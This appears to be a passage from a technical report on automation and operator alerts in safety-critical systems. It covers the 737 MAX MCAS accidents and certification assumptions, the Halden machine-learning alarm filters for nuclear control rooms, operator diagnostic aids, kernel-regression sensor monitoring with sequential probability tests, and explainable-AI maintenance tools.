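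| Repeated nose-down movement of the stabiliser | No alert named MCAS; the pilots felt heavy control forces and could see the trim wheel turn | A real movement, set off by a false reading |

The airspeed and altitude readings differed because the aircraft's computers use angle of attack to correct their pressure measurements. A separate alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more useful, but Boeing disclosed in May 2019 that a software error had disabled it on most MAX aircraft.

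Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarises the recorded data. MCAS first moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and the crew reversed it. After a second activation, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

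Meanwhile the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. This was a sensible attempt at an independent check, but the altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own instruments.

Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The control column shook from take-off to landing. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric stabiliser motor with two cutout switches on the central console, turned it back on, found that the problem returned, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The pilots then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed at their destination. Indonesian investigators later reported that an off-duty pilot had been in the cockpit with them.

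In November 2018 the FAA told airlines about the repeated nose-down movements and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew had that guidance on 10 March 2019. They discussed the switches after the second MCAS activation, and the data suggest that they used them to turn off the electric trim motor. But the stabiliser was still tilted too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the motor responded to the pilots' trim switches again, which suggests that they had turned it back on. Five seconds later MCAS made its last nose-down movement. All 157 people on board died.

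### What certification assumed, and what the tests left out

Before regulators approved the MAX, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS operated when it shouldn't. Boeing rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, meaning that it could increase the pilots' workload or reduce control but was unlikely to cause a disaster. The rating affected how reliable the supporting systems had to be. As FAA guidance allowed, Boeing based the rating on assumptions about how pilots would respond. It assumed that they would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it with the normal controls, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

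Boeing had checked its rating with pilots in an engineering simulator. Boeing moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the forces on the column and noticed the nose drop. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this movement, so the tests left out the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude alerts. The stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left them out.

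Boeing explained that it had wanted to test the response to the movement, whatever its cause. This simplification was not justified, because the cause had other effects on the flight deck and some of them pointed pilots to other problems. The "disagree" alerts suggested checklists for unreliable instruments, while the shaking column suggested an imminent stall, for which a pilot lowers the nose. None of these warnings directed pilots to the cutout switches. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight, who landed safely, worked through three different checklists.

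The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. The evidence for this omission is strong, because Boeing itself described the tests. It is less certain how much the extra alerts contributed to the accidents, because the board was relying on preliminary reports and nobody had compared pilots' reactions with and without those alerts. The board did know that three crews had faced the same kind of fault, and that each had responded differently from the others and from what Boeing had assumed.

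Overload also seems to explain the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one. The Ethiopian pilots soon identified the stabiliser as a problem despite the alerts, but by then the forces on the controls were severe. Critics of the pilots can cite the earlier Lion Air flight, whose crew managed the fault, but that crew did not respond at once either. A safety assessment also has to allow for crews who respond less well.

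The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond quickly and correctly, and it asked for better methods of checking such assumptions. It also called for diagnostic tools to help crews decide which action is most urgent when they face several alerts.

### Comparing the two cases

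The Qantas crew's success does not show that the 737 MAX crews should have coped, because their circumstances were so different. The MAX flight times and heights below are approximate:

| | Qantas 32 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first alerts to end of flight | 1 hour 46 minutes | 11 minutes | Less than 6 minutes |
| Pilots on the flight deck | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Height | Held at 7,400 feet | Mostly near 5,000 feet | Less than 2,000 feet above ground when MCAS began |
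| Autopilot | Available until final approach | Off | Off when MCAS operated |
| Automation acting against the crew | No | Yes | Yes |

The number of alerts is a poor guide to the danger. The Qantas 32 crew faced dozens and the MAX crews only a handful, but the A380 stayed controllable while its crew read the alerts, and time in the holding pattern helped them understand the damage better. On the MAX, MCAS could move the stabiliser again while the crew worked through the wrong checklist.

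Altitude probably mattered less than control of the aircraft, at least for Lion Air, whose plane was not much lower than the A380. The Ethiopian crew had very little altitude to spare from the start. The effect of crew size is harder to assess. Investigators doubted that the extra Qantas pilots had been essential to safety, but on the earlier Lion Air flight, having a third person who was not flying the plane may well have made it easier to think about the cause.

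The alerts also differed in accuracy. The Qantas messages were true, though sometimes contradictory, and the crew could safely follow most of them in order. On the MAX, the most insistent signal was false, and the sensor that triggered it also triggered the stabiliser movement. Ranking alerts by urgency does not help in such a case, because the false one would come first.

### What US law now requires

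In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Starting two years after enactment, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide which action to take first. The 737 MAX has no central system like ECAM. Its alerts came largely from older 737s, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that making a 737 derivative meet all of the current rule 25.1322 would be impractical.

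The deadline threatened two versions still awaiting approval, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10. Boeing argued that giving them a different alerting system from the MAX 8 and 9 could create new risks, since the same pilots might fly several versions. In December 2022, Congress exempted applications that manufacturers had submitted before the 2020 law. In return, it required two changes across the MAX family: a calculated value for angle of attack, as a check on the two physical sensors, and a way for pilots to turn off false stall and overspeed alerts. Airlines have three years after the MAX 10 is certified to make these changes to aircraft already in service.

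Delays in certifying the aircraft have also delayed that timetable. In July 2025, Boeing moved the expected certification of both versions to 2026, mainly because of work on the engine anti-ice system. If the MAX 10 were approved at the end of 2026, airlines would have until the end of 2029 to modify the existing fleet.

The compromise addresses the faults in these accidents more directly than the original requirement would have. A third source of angle-of-attack data makes a bad sensor easier to identify, and turning off a false stall warning removes the most distracting alert. But both changes address only this type of failure, and a central alerting system might help with failures nobody has foreseen.

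Such a system does not guarantee that a crew will identify the fault and find the right procedure. The NTSB compared the MAX accidents with Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with ECAM that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked probes from the successive ECAM messages or connect the messages with the right procedure.

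## The Halden project: learning which control-room alarms to hide

When the reactor trips in an older American control room, operators might have to deal with 20 to 30 alarms on 12 control boards. A digital upgrade can put 150 to 200 on a single screen for the same event, partly because vendors supply the new systems with more alarm points. Operators then have to scroll through the list to find the few alarms that an ordinary trip would not cause.

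Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald (2019), in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, describe an attempt to solve this problem with machine learning. They worked for Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which runs the Halden Reactor Project and its control-room simulator. Idaho National Laboratory had hired the institute under the US Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program. The researchers aimed to hide "expected" alarms, those that are normal in the plant's current state, and leave the unexpected ones on the screen. Engineers can already write fixed suppression rules, but somebody has to run each scenario and log the alarms to hide. The researchers hoped a learning algorithm would need less manual work.

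A year later, *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5* (Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen, 2020) described an improved version that cut one list of 105 alarms to 36. The system was still a simulator prototype, and no licensed crew used it to handle an event in either year's tests.

### How the researchers trained the filter

The simulator represents a generic pressurized-water reactor. It supplied 655 process signals (readings from the simulated plant) about three times a second. The researchers combined these with the states of 751 alarms, recorded as 0 for off and 1 for on. They chose scenarios, such as steady operation at full power or a manual reactor trip, and treated the alarms that came on in fault-free runs as expected, rather than labelling the plant's state moment by moment.

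The researchers made 11 runs for the 2019 version. The first three covered seven and a half hours at full power with nothing wrong. Later runs added manual trips, and some also included faults to test the result. The researchers tried two kinds of neural network. One predicted the alarms directly from the process signals. The other was an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. The reconstruction is poor when the input is unlike the training data, so a large error suggests something abnormal.

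Accuracy would have been a misleading score because only about a quarter of the recorded moments had any alarm on, so a network that always predicted no alarms would have been right most of the time. For the direct predictor, the researchers instead measured recall, the share of active alarms that the network predicted. The autoencoder wrongly predicted five alarms in the validation data, and one of them, "Reactor trip manual", accounted for 3,232 of the 3,243 wrong readings. That alarm should be among the most expected after an operator trips the reactor by hand.

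The researchers also tried the networks live. They tripped the reactor and, two minutes later, started a leak of about 100 gallons a minute from the reactor's cooling water into another cooling system. An experienced operator checked the output and found that the networks had filtered some alarms correctly, filtered others incorrectly, and left some on the list that they should have removed. The researchers made adjustments but had no time to test again.

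For the 2020 version they made 20 runs and used long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a type of network component that carries information from one moment to the next. The filter worked in four steps:

1. The network took in about 10 seconds of the 655 process signals.
2. It compressed them and predicted a value for each of the 751 alarms, close to 1 if the alarm should be on and close to 0 if it should be off.
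3. The software subtracted each prediction from the alarm's actual state.
4. If the difference was more than 0.8, the software marked the alarm as unexpected.

With a threshold of 0.8, an alarm that is on counts as unexpected if the network predicted 0.1, because the difference is 0.9. If the network predicted 0.3, the difference is 0.7 and the alarm counts as expected, even though the prediction was closer to "off" than to "on". The threshold therefore favours hiding alarms when the network is unsure. The user could change it while the software was running.

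The method also depends on what the researchers kept out of the training data. Alarms mostly follow from the process signals. For example, a low-pressure alarm comes on because the pressure is low. A network trained on enough leaks could learn to predict that alarm during a leak, and the software would then mark it as expected. The researchers avoided this by training on what they considered normal for each scenario, so they could not correct the filter's mistakes in accidents just by adding accidents to the training data.

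### What the simulator tests found

The researchers prepared four scenarios in 2020 and dropped two, a heat-up after refuelling and a reactor start-up, mainly because few alarms changed. They tested the filter on a normal shutdown and on a trip from full power with safety injection. They then added faults to both:

| Test | Alarms on the list | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shutdown and cooldown | 38 | Marked 32 as expected and wrongly flagged 6 |
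| Same run, with a failed steam-flow reading and a feedwater pump trip | 41 | Flagged all 3 new alarms |
| Same run, then a steam-line break | 89 | Flagged 46 of the 48 new alarms |
| Full power, then a growing leak that trips the reactor | 105 | Flagged 36 |

In the normal shutdown, the filter recognised 84% of the expected alarms. In an earlier run of the full-power scenario, it recognised only 42 of 80 expected alarms, and in the run before that it recognised none of the new ones after the trip.

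Langstrand and colleagues found the leak results most encouraging. Seven of the first 50 alarms stood out as unexpected, and in their view these seven showed why the reactor had tripped and safety injection had started. Later unexpected alarms pointed to rising humidity in the containment building. But the researchers did not publish an expert's list of which of the 105 alarms were truly unexpected, so readers can't tell how many of the 36 flagged alarms belonged on the short list, or how many of the other 69 should have been on it.

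They report that the filter hid none of the anomalies they introduced. In the shutdown tests, it correctly flagged 49 alarms caused by faults. That is too few to establish a low miss rate. If errors were independent, a filter that missed 2% of unexpected alarms would still have a 37% chance of flagging 49 in a row. The tests also followed the same procedures as the training runs, and the shutdown scenario gives nearly identical results each time, so it is easy to learn.

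The steam-line break exposed a different limit, which is that hiding expected alarms does little when a serious accident produces a flood of unexpected ones. The filter correctly treated almost everything as abnormal for a routine shutdown, so 55 of the 89 alarms stood out, including the six it had flagged by mistake earlier.

### What the tests left out

Two former licensed operators of the plant on which the simulator is modelled reviewed the 2020 work. They declined to say whether the filter had suppressed the right alarms and let the right ones through, because they thought the report lacked the detail needed to judge.

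They said that in the steam-line break test, the screen of 89 alarms would not have led them quickly to the break, because the filter did not distinguish important abnormal alarms from unimportant ones. The closing of the main steam isolation valves, for example, is abnormal but results from the break. High pressure in the containment building would have been a better clue. In the leak scenario, they said, falling pressure and water level would have drawn the crew's attention to the plant itself, and the crew would have tripped the reactor by hand before the automatic trip.

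After a reactor trip, crews follow emergency procedures, so an alarm screen has to be quite specific to help them. The review suggested that the filter might be most useful in events that do not trip the reactor, although the project had set out to handle alarms after a trip. For example, if a relief valve opened, a prominent alarm could prompt the crew to close the isolation valve. Crews needed to do this at Three Mile Island, though a filter could not have corrected the misleading valve light there.

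The researchers had planned to compare the learned filter with one built by human experts, but the pandemic and problems with simulator access prevented it. The reason for using machine learning was to save labour. Setting up and testing a new scenario took about four hours, and training took 10 to 15 minutes for each state, but without the comparison nobody knows whether that is less work than writing the rules, or whether the results are as good.

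The tests also did not measure whether a crew diagnosed faults faster or more accurately with the filter. The researchers did not use data from a real plant, where sensors drift and maintenance leaves equipment out of service. They did not test what happens when an expected alarm fails to appear, which can also signal trouble.

### What a small error rate means: an illustration

The Halden tests do not provide the error rates needed to judge the risk to a crew, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a trip sets off 180 alarms, 177 expected and 3 unexpected. A filter hides 95% of the expected alarms and wrongly hides 2% of the unexpected ones.

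The filter leaves about 9 of the 177 expected alarms (5%) and nearly always all 3 unexpected ones. The operator reads about 12 alarms instead of 180, and about a quarter of them are useful, compared with less than 2% before. If the errors are independent, the filter hides at least one unexpected alarm in about 6% of such trips (1 − 0.98³).

The errors may well not be independent, because one fault can cause all three alarms and the same network classifies them. In the extreme case, the filter hides either all three alarms or none. The chance of losing at least one alarm then falls to 2%, but the chance of losing all three rises from 8 in a million to 2 in 100. If the errors were independent, the crew would nearly always have at least two of the three alarms left.

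### Hiding the alarm that matters

Even if the 2% error rate is accurate, it applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A filter could do far worse in a plant state absent from its training data, and accidents often involve such states. If the miss rate rose to 30%, the chance of hiding at least one of the three alarms would be about 66%. Some of the official ranges for the process signals were wrong, so the Halden researchers scaled each signal by the highest and lowest values in their own recordings. This is a particular weakness in an unfamiliar accident, when readings can go beyond those values and the network's predictions have no basis in training.

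One reply is to let operators call up the full list. An earlier experiment in the Halden simulator offers some support for this. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), O'Hara, Brown and colleagues had six two-person crews of professional operators complete 16 trials each, with fixed rules removing up to about 75% of alarms. The operators preferred the largest reduction, as long as they could call up the hidden alarms, and did not identify any important information that the rules had removed. But they were reluctant to scroll through long alarm lists and often gave up when they were busy. Operators may therefore miss a hidden alarm when they most need it, even if they can call it up.

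The 2020 review proposed a safer arrangement that leaves the normal alarm display unchanged and shows the filter's output on a separate screen. The crew would not have to ask for anything, and a fault in the filter could not remove an alarm from the main display. The drawback is that the crew would still see the original flood of alarms. The test display already showed the two lists side by side, but only so the researchers could compare them.

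Another option is to rank alarms instead of hiding them. O'Hara and colleagues also tested this, by moving less important alarms to a separate screen. Operators liked it less than suppression because they found little of use on the low-priority screen and worried about being distracted or reading the wrong list. Their preference is weak evidence on safety, because the crews handled every disturbance well with all the designs and measured performance hardly changed. Ranking would at least leave a wrongly demoted alarm where someone could notice it.

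A designer could also make the software restore the full alarm list when the plant stops resembling any state in the training data. Neither Halden report describes such a fallback. The 2019 autoencoder might have supplied a trigger, because it reproduced the process signals as well as the alarms, and a poor reproduction suggests unfamiliar conditions. The 2020 network predicted only the alarms, but a sudden rise in unexpected alarms could trigger the fallback. That would have worked for the steam-line break, though a slow leak after an apparently normal trip might cause too few unexpected alarms to trigger it. The fallback would also show the crew every alarm in the middle of an emergency, so they would need practice working without the filter.

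### Offering a diagnosis instead

Other researchers have tried to tell operators what is probably wrong. Idaho National Laboratory built the Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) around PROAID, diagnostic software from Argonne National Laboratory. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues tested a prototype with three licensed crews, nine operators in all (*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, 2017).

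PROAID combines a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments with data from steady operation. When PROAID detects a fault, COSS highlights the suspect equipment in yellow-green, describes the problem and brings up a procedure. The operator decides whether the diagnosis is right and whether to carry out the procedure.

In one simulator run, a small leak began in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system for treatment. PROAID detected it within 18 seconds, while the ordinary alarms would have taken 26 minutes to go off. PROAID could only narrow the location to a section of the line and could not tell a break from a blockage. In another run, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any alarm, and operators using COSS diagnosed it within two minutes. An alarm filter could not have helped at that stage in either case, because no alarms had gone off.

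These results come from a few chosen faults, and Ulrich and colleagues do not report how often PROAID was wrong. In the 2016 sessions, with two of the crews, the diagnoses came from an analysis prepared in advance. Because there were so few operators, the researchers relied mainly on their comments rather than on performance measurements. The comments were largely positive, but the operators worried that a highlighted component could fix their attention on the wrong place. For the leaking pipe, they would have preferred to be alerted to the reduced flow.

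The designers let operators dismiss a warning and showed the suspect part with the equipment around it. A version for the turbine also replaced readings it flagged as faulty with estimates and displayed a message about the change. This could keep an operator from acting on a bad sensor reading, but the operator needs the original reading to check whether the software was right. When Ulrich and colleagues published their results, no operating plant had installed such a system.

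A crew can catch a wrong diagnosis more easily than a wrongly hidden alarm if it still has the alarms and gauges to check the diagnosis against. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display designed around that comparison. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably outside their training data and can perform worse in a real plant than in the simulator that supplied the data.

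The display gives the most likely diagnosis and the number of the matching procedure. The operator can select the diagnosis to see other candidates, each with a confidence level. A plant diagram shows which systems contributed most to the result, and a colour-coded panel shows the time left before the reactor trips. The operator can also open the readings and trends behind each item.

The most useful check is probably a table of the conditions for entering the procedure, each marked true or false. It compares plant readings with requirements people wrote in advance, so it does not rely on the diagnostic model's confidence, which may be high even when the model is wrong. It still relies on the plant's sensors, so the display also warns of signals that appear faulty. Cho and Lee have built the interface but not yet tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a simulator and measure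 operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

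## Pattern-recognition monitoring of nuclear sensors and equipment

Most machine learning in nuclear plants analyzes sensor readings before an alarm goes off, whereas the Halden filter worked on alarms that had already gone off. The software uses the other sensors to calculate what each reading should be at that moment, and flags a mismatch that may be far too small to set off an alarm. For example, a bearing at 70°C can be well within its limit but still too hot for a lightly loaded pump on a cold day. The flag usually goes to an analyst or a system engineer rather than to the control room.

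### How kernel regression estimates a reading

Auto-associative kernel regression is one of the simplest of these methods. It is called "auto-associative" because it takes in a set of readings and estimates what those same readings should have been. Seibert, Hines and colleagues (2007) applied it to three groups of sensors from nuclear plants, covering pressurizer level, part of a reactor protection system and the water level in a steam generator. In one group the sensors were redundant, and in the other two they measured different things.

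The method has five steps:

1. Engineers collect readings from periods when the equipment was healthy. Each stored state is a list of what all the sensors read at one moment.
2. The software measures the distance from the current reading to each stored state. It squares the difference for each sensor and adds up the squares to get d².
3. It gives each stored state a weight, exp(−d²/2h²). This is the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, so close states count heavily and distant ones hardly at all. The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
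4. It averages the stored states in proportion to their weights. The result is the estimate.
5. It subtracts the estimate from the current reading, which leaves one residual for each sensor.

Engineers normally rescale the signals first. Otherwise a pressure in the thousands would swamp a vibration reading of less than one.

Suppose a machine has two sensors and three stored states: (100, 50), (102, 51) and (104, 52). The bandwidth is 1. The machine's true state is (104, 52), but sensor two has drifted and reads 50, so the software receives (104, 50).

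| Stored state | d² from (104, 50) | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 50) | 16 | 0.0003 | Less than 1% |
| (102, 51) | 5 | 0.0821 | 38% |
| (104, 52) | 4 | 0.1353 | 62% |

The weighted average is about (103.24, 51.62), so the residuals are +0.76 for sensor one and −1.62 for sensor two. The method detects a problem, and the faulty sensor has the larger residual. But sensor two reads 2 units low, so its residual is about a fifth too small, and sensor one appears to read too high although it has no fault.

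Both errors occur because the faulty reading affects which stored states count as close, which shifts the estimate towards the faulty value. Here it gave more than a third of the weight to the middle state, which has lower values for both sensors. Engineers call this spillover. A bigger fault makes it worse. If sensor two reads 48 instead of 50, the healthy sensor's residual grows to +1.69, which is larger than the faulty sensor's residual in the original example.

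The size of the effect depends on choices that the engineer makes:

| Version of the example | Residual of healthy sensor one | Residual of sensor two, which is 2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original, bandwidth 1 | +0.76 | −1.62 |
| Bandwidth 0.5 | +0.24 | −1.88 |
| Bandwidth 2 | +1.26 | −1.37 |
| Bandwidth 1, with a third sensor that moves exactly like sensor one | +0.15 | −1.92 |

The narrow bandwidth looks better in this table, but it would cause more false alerts unless the engineer also stored more states. For example, a healthy reading of (100.6, 50.3) lies between two stored states. The residual for sensor one is 0.06 with a bandwidth of 1, but it rises to 0.56 with a bandwidth of 0.5 because the estimate stays close to the nearest stored state.

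Adding a sensor helps more than adjusting the bandwidth, because when only two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. A reading of (104, 50) could mean that sensor two is wrong, but the software would receive the same reading if the machine were at (100, 50) and sensor one read 4 units too high. Kernel regression attributes the fault to sensor two only because that explanation requires a smaller error. If a third sensor agrees with sensor one, the evidence that sensor two is wrong is much stronger, provided that sensors one and three don't share a fault.

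### Two conditions that defeat the method

If the machine moves to a healthy state that is unlike any in the library, such as (110, 55), the software estimates (104, 52), its closest match, because an average of stored states can't lie outside their range. Both sensors then seem to read too high, and the engineer gets two false alerts because the plant is running at a higher load than before. Engineers can add the new state to the library, but they must first confirm that it is healthy. If they add readings from a machine that is slowly wearing out, the software will treat the wear as normal.

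The opposite failure is a sensor drift that raises no alarm. If the machine is at (104, 52) and both sensors drift together until they read (102, 51), the reading matches a stored state and both residuals are zero. The NRC staff raised the same concern about groups of pressure transmitters drifting together. Adjusting the model cannot reveal such a drift, so somebody has to check the sensors against a measurement from outside the group.

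During start-up and shutdown, the same set of readings can be normal or abnormal depending on what came just before, but the basic method ignores the order of readings. Ahmed, Zio and Heo, in *Fault Detection by Signal Reconstruction in Nuclear Power Plants*, applied a version designed for these transients that compares readings in time as well as in value.

### Turning residuals into alerts

Residuals are never exactly zero, so the software needs a rule for deciding when one matters. With a simple limit, as with any threshold, reducing misses increases false alarms. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, detects small, persistent shifts better because it accumulates evidence over many readings.

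The test compares two explanations of the residuals: that they scatter around zero, or that they scatter around some shifted value, M. If the scatter follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each new residual r adds this amount to a running score:

(M / σ²) × (r − M / 2)

A residual closer to M than to zero raises the score, and one closer to zero lowers it. The engineer sets the score's limits by choosing α, the chance of an alert when nothing has shifted, and β, the chance of missing a real shift of size M. The software raises an alert if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α). If the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the software accepts the sensor as normal and resets the score to zero.

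With σ = 1, M = 1, α = 0.1% and β = 1%, the upper limit is about 6.9 and the lower limit about −4.6. Sensor two in the original example reads low, so the test checks for a downward shift and counts the residual as +1.62. Without random scatter, each reading adds 1.12 to the score, and the alert comes at the seventh reading. With scatter included, a fixed limit at three standard deviations would flag only about one reading in 12 from the same sensor.

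The sequential test does not remove spillover, however. Sensor one is healthy, but its steady residual of 0.76 is closer to 1 than to 0, so its score also rises, by 0.26 a reading. It triggers an alert at the 27th reading. The software therefore raises two alerts for one fault, although their order and size give the analyst a good clue to which sensor is faulty.

Even an error rate of 0.1% can produce many false alerts, because it applies to each decision and the test runs continuously. The test takes about 10 readings to clear a healthy sensor. At one reading a minute, that makes 144 decisions a day for each signal, or 72,000 for 500 signals, and up to about 72 false alerts a day. Testing for shifts in both directions would roughly double that number. The formula also assumes that successive readings are independent, but readings from real equipment tend to resemble each other, which usually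 increases false alerts further. Engineers can reduce them by looking for larger shifts, taking readings further apart or requiring an alert to persist, but each of these delays the detection of a real fault.

### Related methods

Argonne National Laboratory's multivariate state estimation technique also compares the current reading with a library of healthy states. The main difference from kernel regression, which weights each stored state by its distance from the reading, is that Argonne's technique also accounts for how similar the stored states are to each other. This keeps a cluster of nearly identical states from being counted many times over. Ma's *Review of on-line Monitoring Techniques for Nuclear Power Plants* lists it as one of three well-known techniques, along with auto-associative neural networks and principal component analysis, which describes many correlated signals with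 a few combined ones.

Autoencoders, which the Halden researchers tried on alarms in 2019, use a trained network instead of the library of past states. The residual is again the difference between the readings and the network's reconstruction of them. Autoencoders can represent more complicated relationships, but unlike kernel regression, they don't let an engineer look up which past states produced an estimate. A faulty input can still distort the reconstruction of healthy signals.

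Halden has worked on sensor monitoring since 1994. *Large-scale signal reconstruction for sensor monitoring and diagnostics in nuclear power plants* describes its system, PEANO, which first sorts plant conditions into groups and then applies auto-associative networks. PEANO worked well in several practical applications, but a single model could handle only a limited number of signals. This limit is one reason to build separate models for separate pieces of equipment, which also keeps a fault in one pump from distorting the estimates for another.

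### What monitoring centres can show

Utilities such as Dominion Energy and Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG), which owns the Salem plant in New Jersey, monitor equipment from centres that do not control it. An analyst typically screens the software's flags before passing any to the plant. If one temperature reading changes but related readings do not, the sensor is probably faulty. If the bearing temperature, vibration and motor current all change, the machine probably has a problem. The system engineer and the plant's maintenance staff then decide whether to inspect it, plan a repair or keep monitoring it.

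Utilities seem to publish little about how well this monitoring works, and Dominion's slides also include little about it. A list of faults caught would help readers judge a monitoring centre, but they would also need the number of flags that analysts dismissed, the faults that developed without a flag, and the hours that staff spent on those flags and faults. Missed faults are especially easy to leave out, because a pump that fails without warning appears in the plant's maintenance records but may never appear in the centre's records.

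The savings are uncertain too. When technicians replace a worn bearing early, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. Some of the failures a centre claims to have prevented might not have happened before the next planned outage, and a technician on an ordinary inspection round might have caught others.

Staffing depends mostly on the false-alert rate. At half an hour each, the 72 daily false alerts in the sequential-test example would take 36 hours of work a day. A centre therefore has to raise its thresholds, combine related alerts or dismiss many alerts after a glance. Raising thresholds and combining alerts can hide real faults, but engineers can measure this effect in advance. The effect of quick dismissals is harder to measure because it depends on the analyst, the time of day and how many false alerts came before.

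### Replacing some calibrations

Nuclear plants traditionally calibrate safety-related transmitters on a schedule, usually during refuelling outages, whether or not the instruments have drifted. The work takes time, can expose technicians to radiation and occasionally introduces an error into an accurate instrument. With online monitoring, plants can calibrate only the transmitters that need it.

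A report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, argued that monitoring instrument channels could let plants calibrate them less often. In a 2000 evaluation, the NRC accepted the general concept, but a plant that wanted longer calibration intervals for safety-related instruments still had to apply for a licence change and satisfy 14 requirements.

One of the main technical concerns is that a drifting transmitter can pull the software's estimate of the true value towards its own reading. The software then underestimates the drift, and the plant may leave the instrument in service when it is outside its allowed error. The plant therefore has to include the uncertainty of the estimate when it sets its limits.

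Another difficulty is that a plant spends most of its time at one operating point. A pressurizer transmitter can be accurate at the normal 2235 psig and still be wrong at 1865 psig, where it has to trip the reactor. Months of agreement at full power are little evidence of its accuracy at the trip pressure. Readings from start-up and shutdown help because the pressure then passes through a wider range.

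To prepare its staff for applications, the NRC hired the University of Tennessee to write a review in several volumes, and the first appeared in 2006. The second volume of *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008) covers the theory.

The NRC accepted the concept in 2000 but did not approve its use for pressure transmitters until 2021. Vogtle was the first plant to use the approval. Comparing each transmitter with its group's average is simpler than kernel regression, and an analyst can check a flagged transmitter with a calculator.

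The consequences of an error are also limited. The monitoring software does not trip the reactor or block a trip, and the automatic protection still requires two of four transmitters to agree. Undetected drift in one transmitter would usually not prevent the others from triggering a trip. Drift common to several would be more serious, so the approved method keeps some direct calibration.

### Explaining a diagnosis to the engineer

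Kernel regression can flag abnormal readings but cannot identify the fault that caused them. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have worked with PSEG on models that diagnose the fault and provide an explanation for the diagnosis. They focused on the circulating water system, which pumps cooling water through the condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water. Debris can foul the waterboxes through which this cooling water enters and leaves. Less water then flows through the condenser, and it tends to heat up more.

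In *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (2022), Agarwal, Walker and colleagues trained three kinds of model to distinguish fouling from healthy operation. Two combined many decision trees, and the third was a deep neural network. The inputs included the rise in water temperature, the motor current, and the motor's winding and bearing temperatures. The researchers also left out some of these signals in turn to see how the predictions and explanations changed.

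They used two standard methods to explain the models' predictions. Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) divides a prediction among the inputs by each one's contribution, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) makes small changes to the inputs of one case, measures how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. In one example, a tree-based model classified a waterbox as fouled with 82% confidence, and LIME listed the inputs that supported or weighed against that classification.

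Such a list can help an engineer catch a bad prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that one bearing temperature was higher in summer than in winter. If most of the fouling in the training data happened in one season, a model could learn to use that temperature to predict fouling from the time of year. An engineer who saw it at the top of the list would have reason to doubt the prediction. But SHAP and LIME only describe how the model reached its answer, which may be wrong even when the reasons look sensible. They also use the same sensor readings as the model, so they don't give the engineer independent evidence.

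Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, added two checks. One measures how far new data lie from the training data, since a model is less reliable in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Kernel regression already computes a similar measure. In the (110, 55) example, the distance to every stored state is large, so the software could warn that its estimate is unreliable. The other check estimates whether it is worth paying for more information, such as an extra inspection, before acting on the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented probabilities and repair costs.

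They also built a display that people with different jobs can adjust. The version for monitoring-centre staff lets them compare each predicted trend with the measured one and plot several signals together. The researchers call their approach "trust but verify" because nuclear staff habitually avoid basing a decision on a single source of data.

User testing has been modest. In 2022, participants made maintenance decisions with a prototype of the display. Agarwal and colleagues afterwards listed what was still missing, including an interface that goes deeper into the diagnosis and a model whose steps match how users think about the equipment.

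In 2023, Walker and colleagues surveyed people at a nuclear instrumentation conference. They asked whether the application gave enough information, whether participants were comfortable not knowing how the algorithm worked, and whether they would follow its recommendation if it contradicted their own view. The researchers concluded that participants would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, as long as the application gave them enough information to trust it.

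That is encouraging for anyone who wants engineers to use the software, but it does not show that the software improves decisions. People can be comfortable with a wrong diagnosis, and a persuasive display might make them more comfortable with it. The conference audience also had no real equipment at stake. Walker and colleagues proposed a more useful experiment, in which participants would make decisions with and without the model's recommendation to test whether it helped. The experiment would have to include some cases in which the model is wrong.

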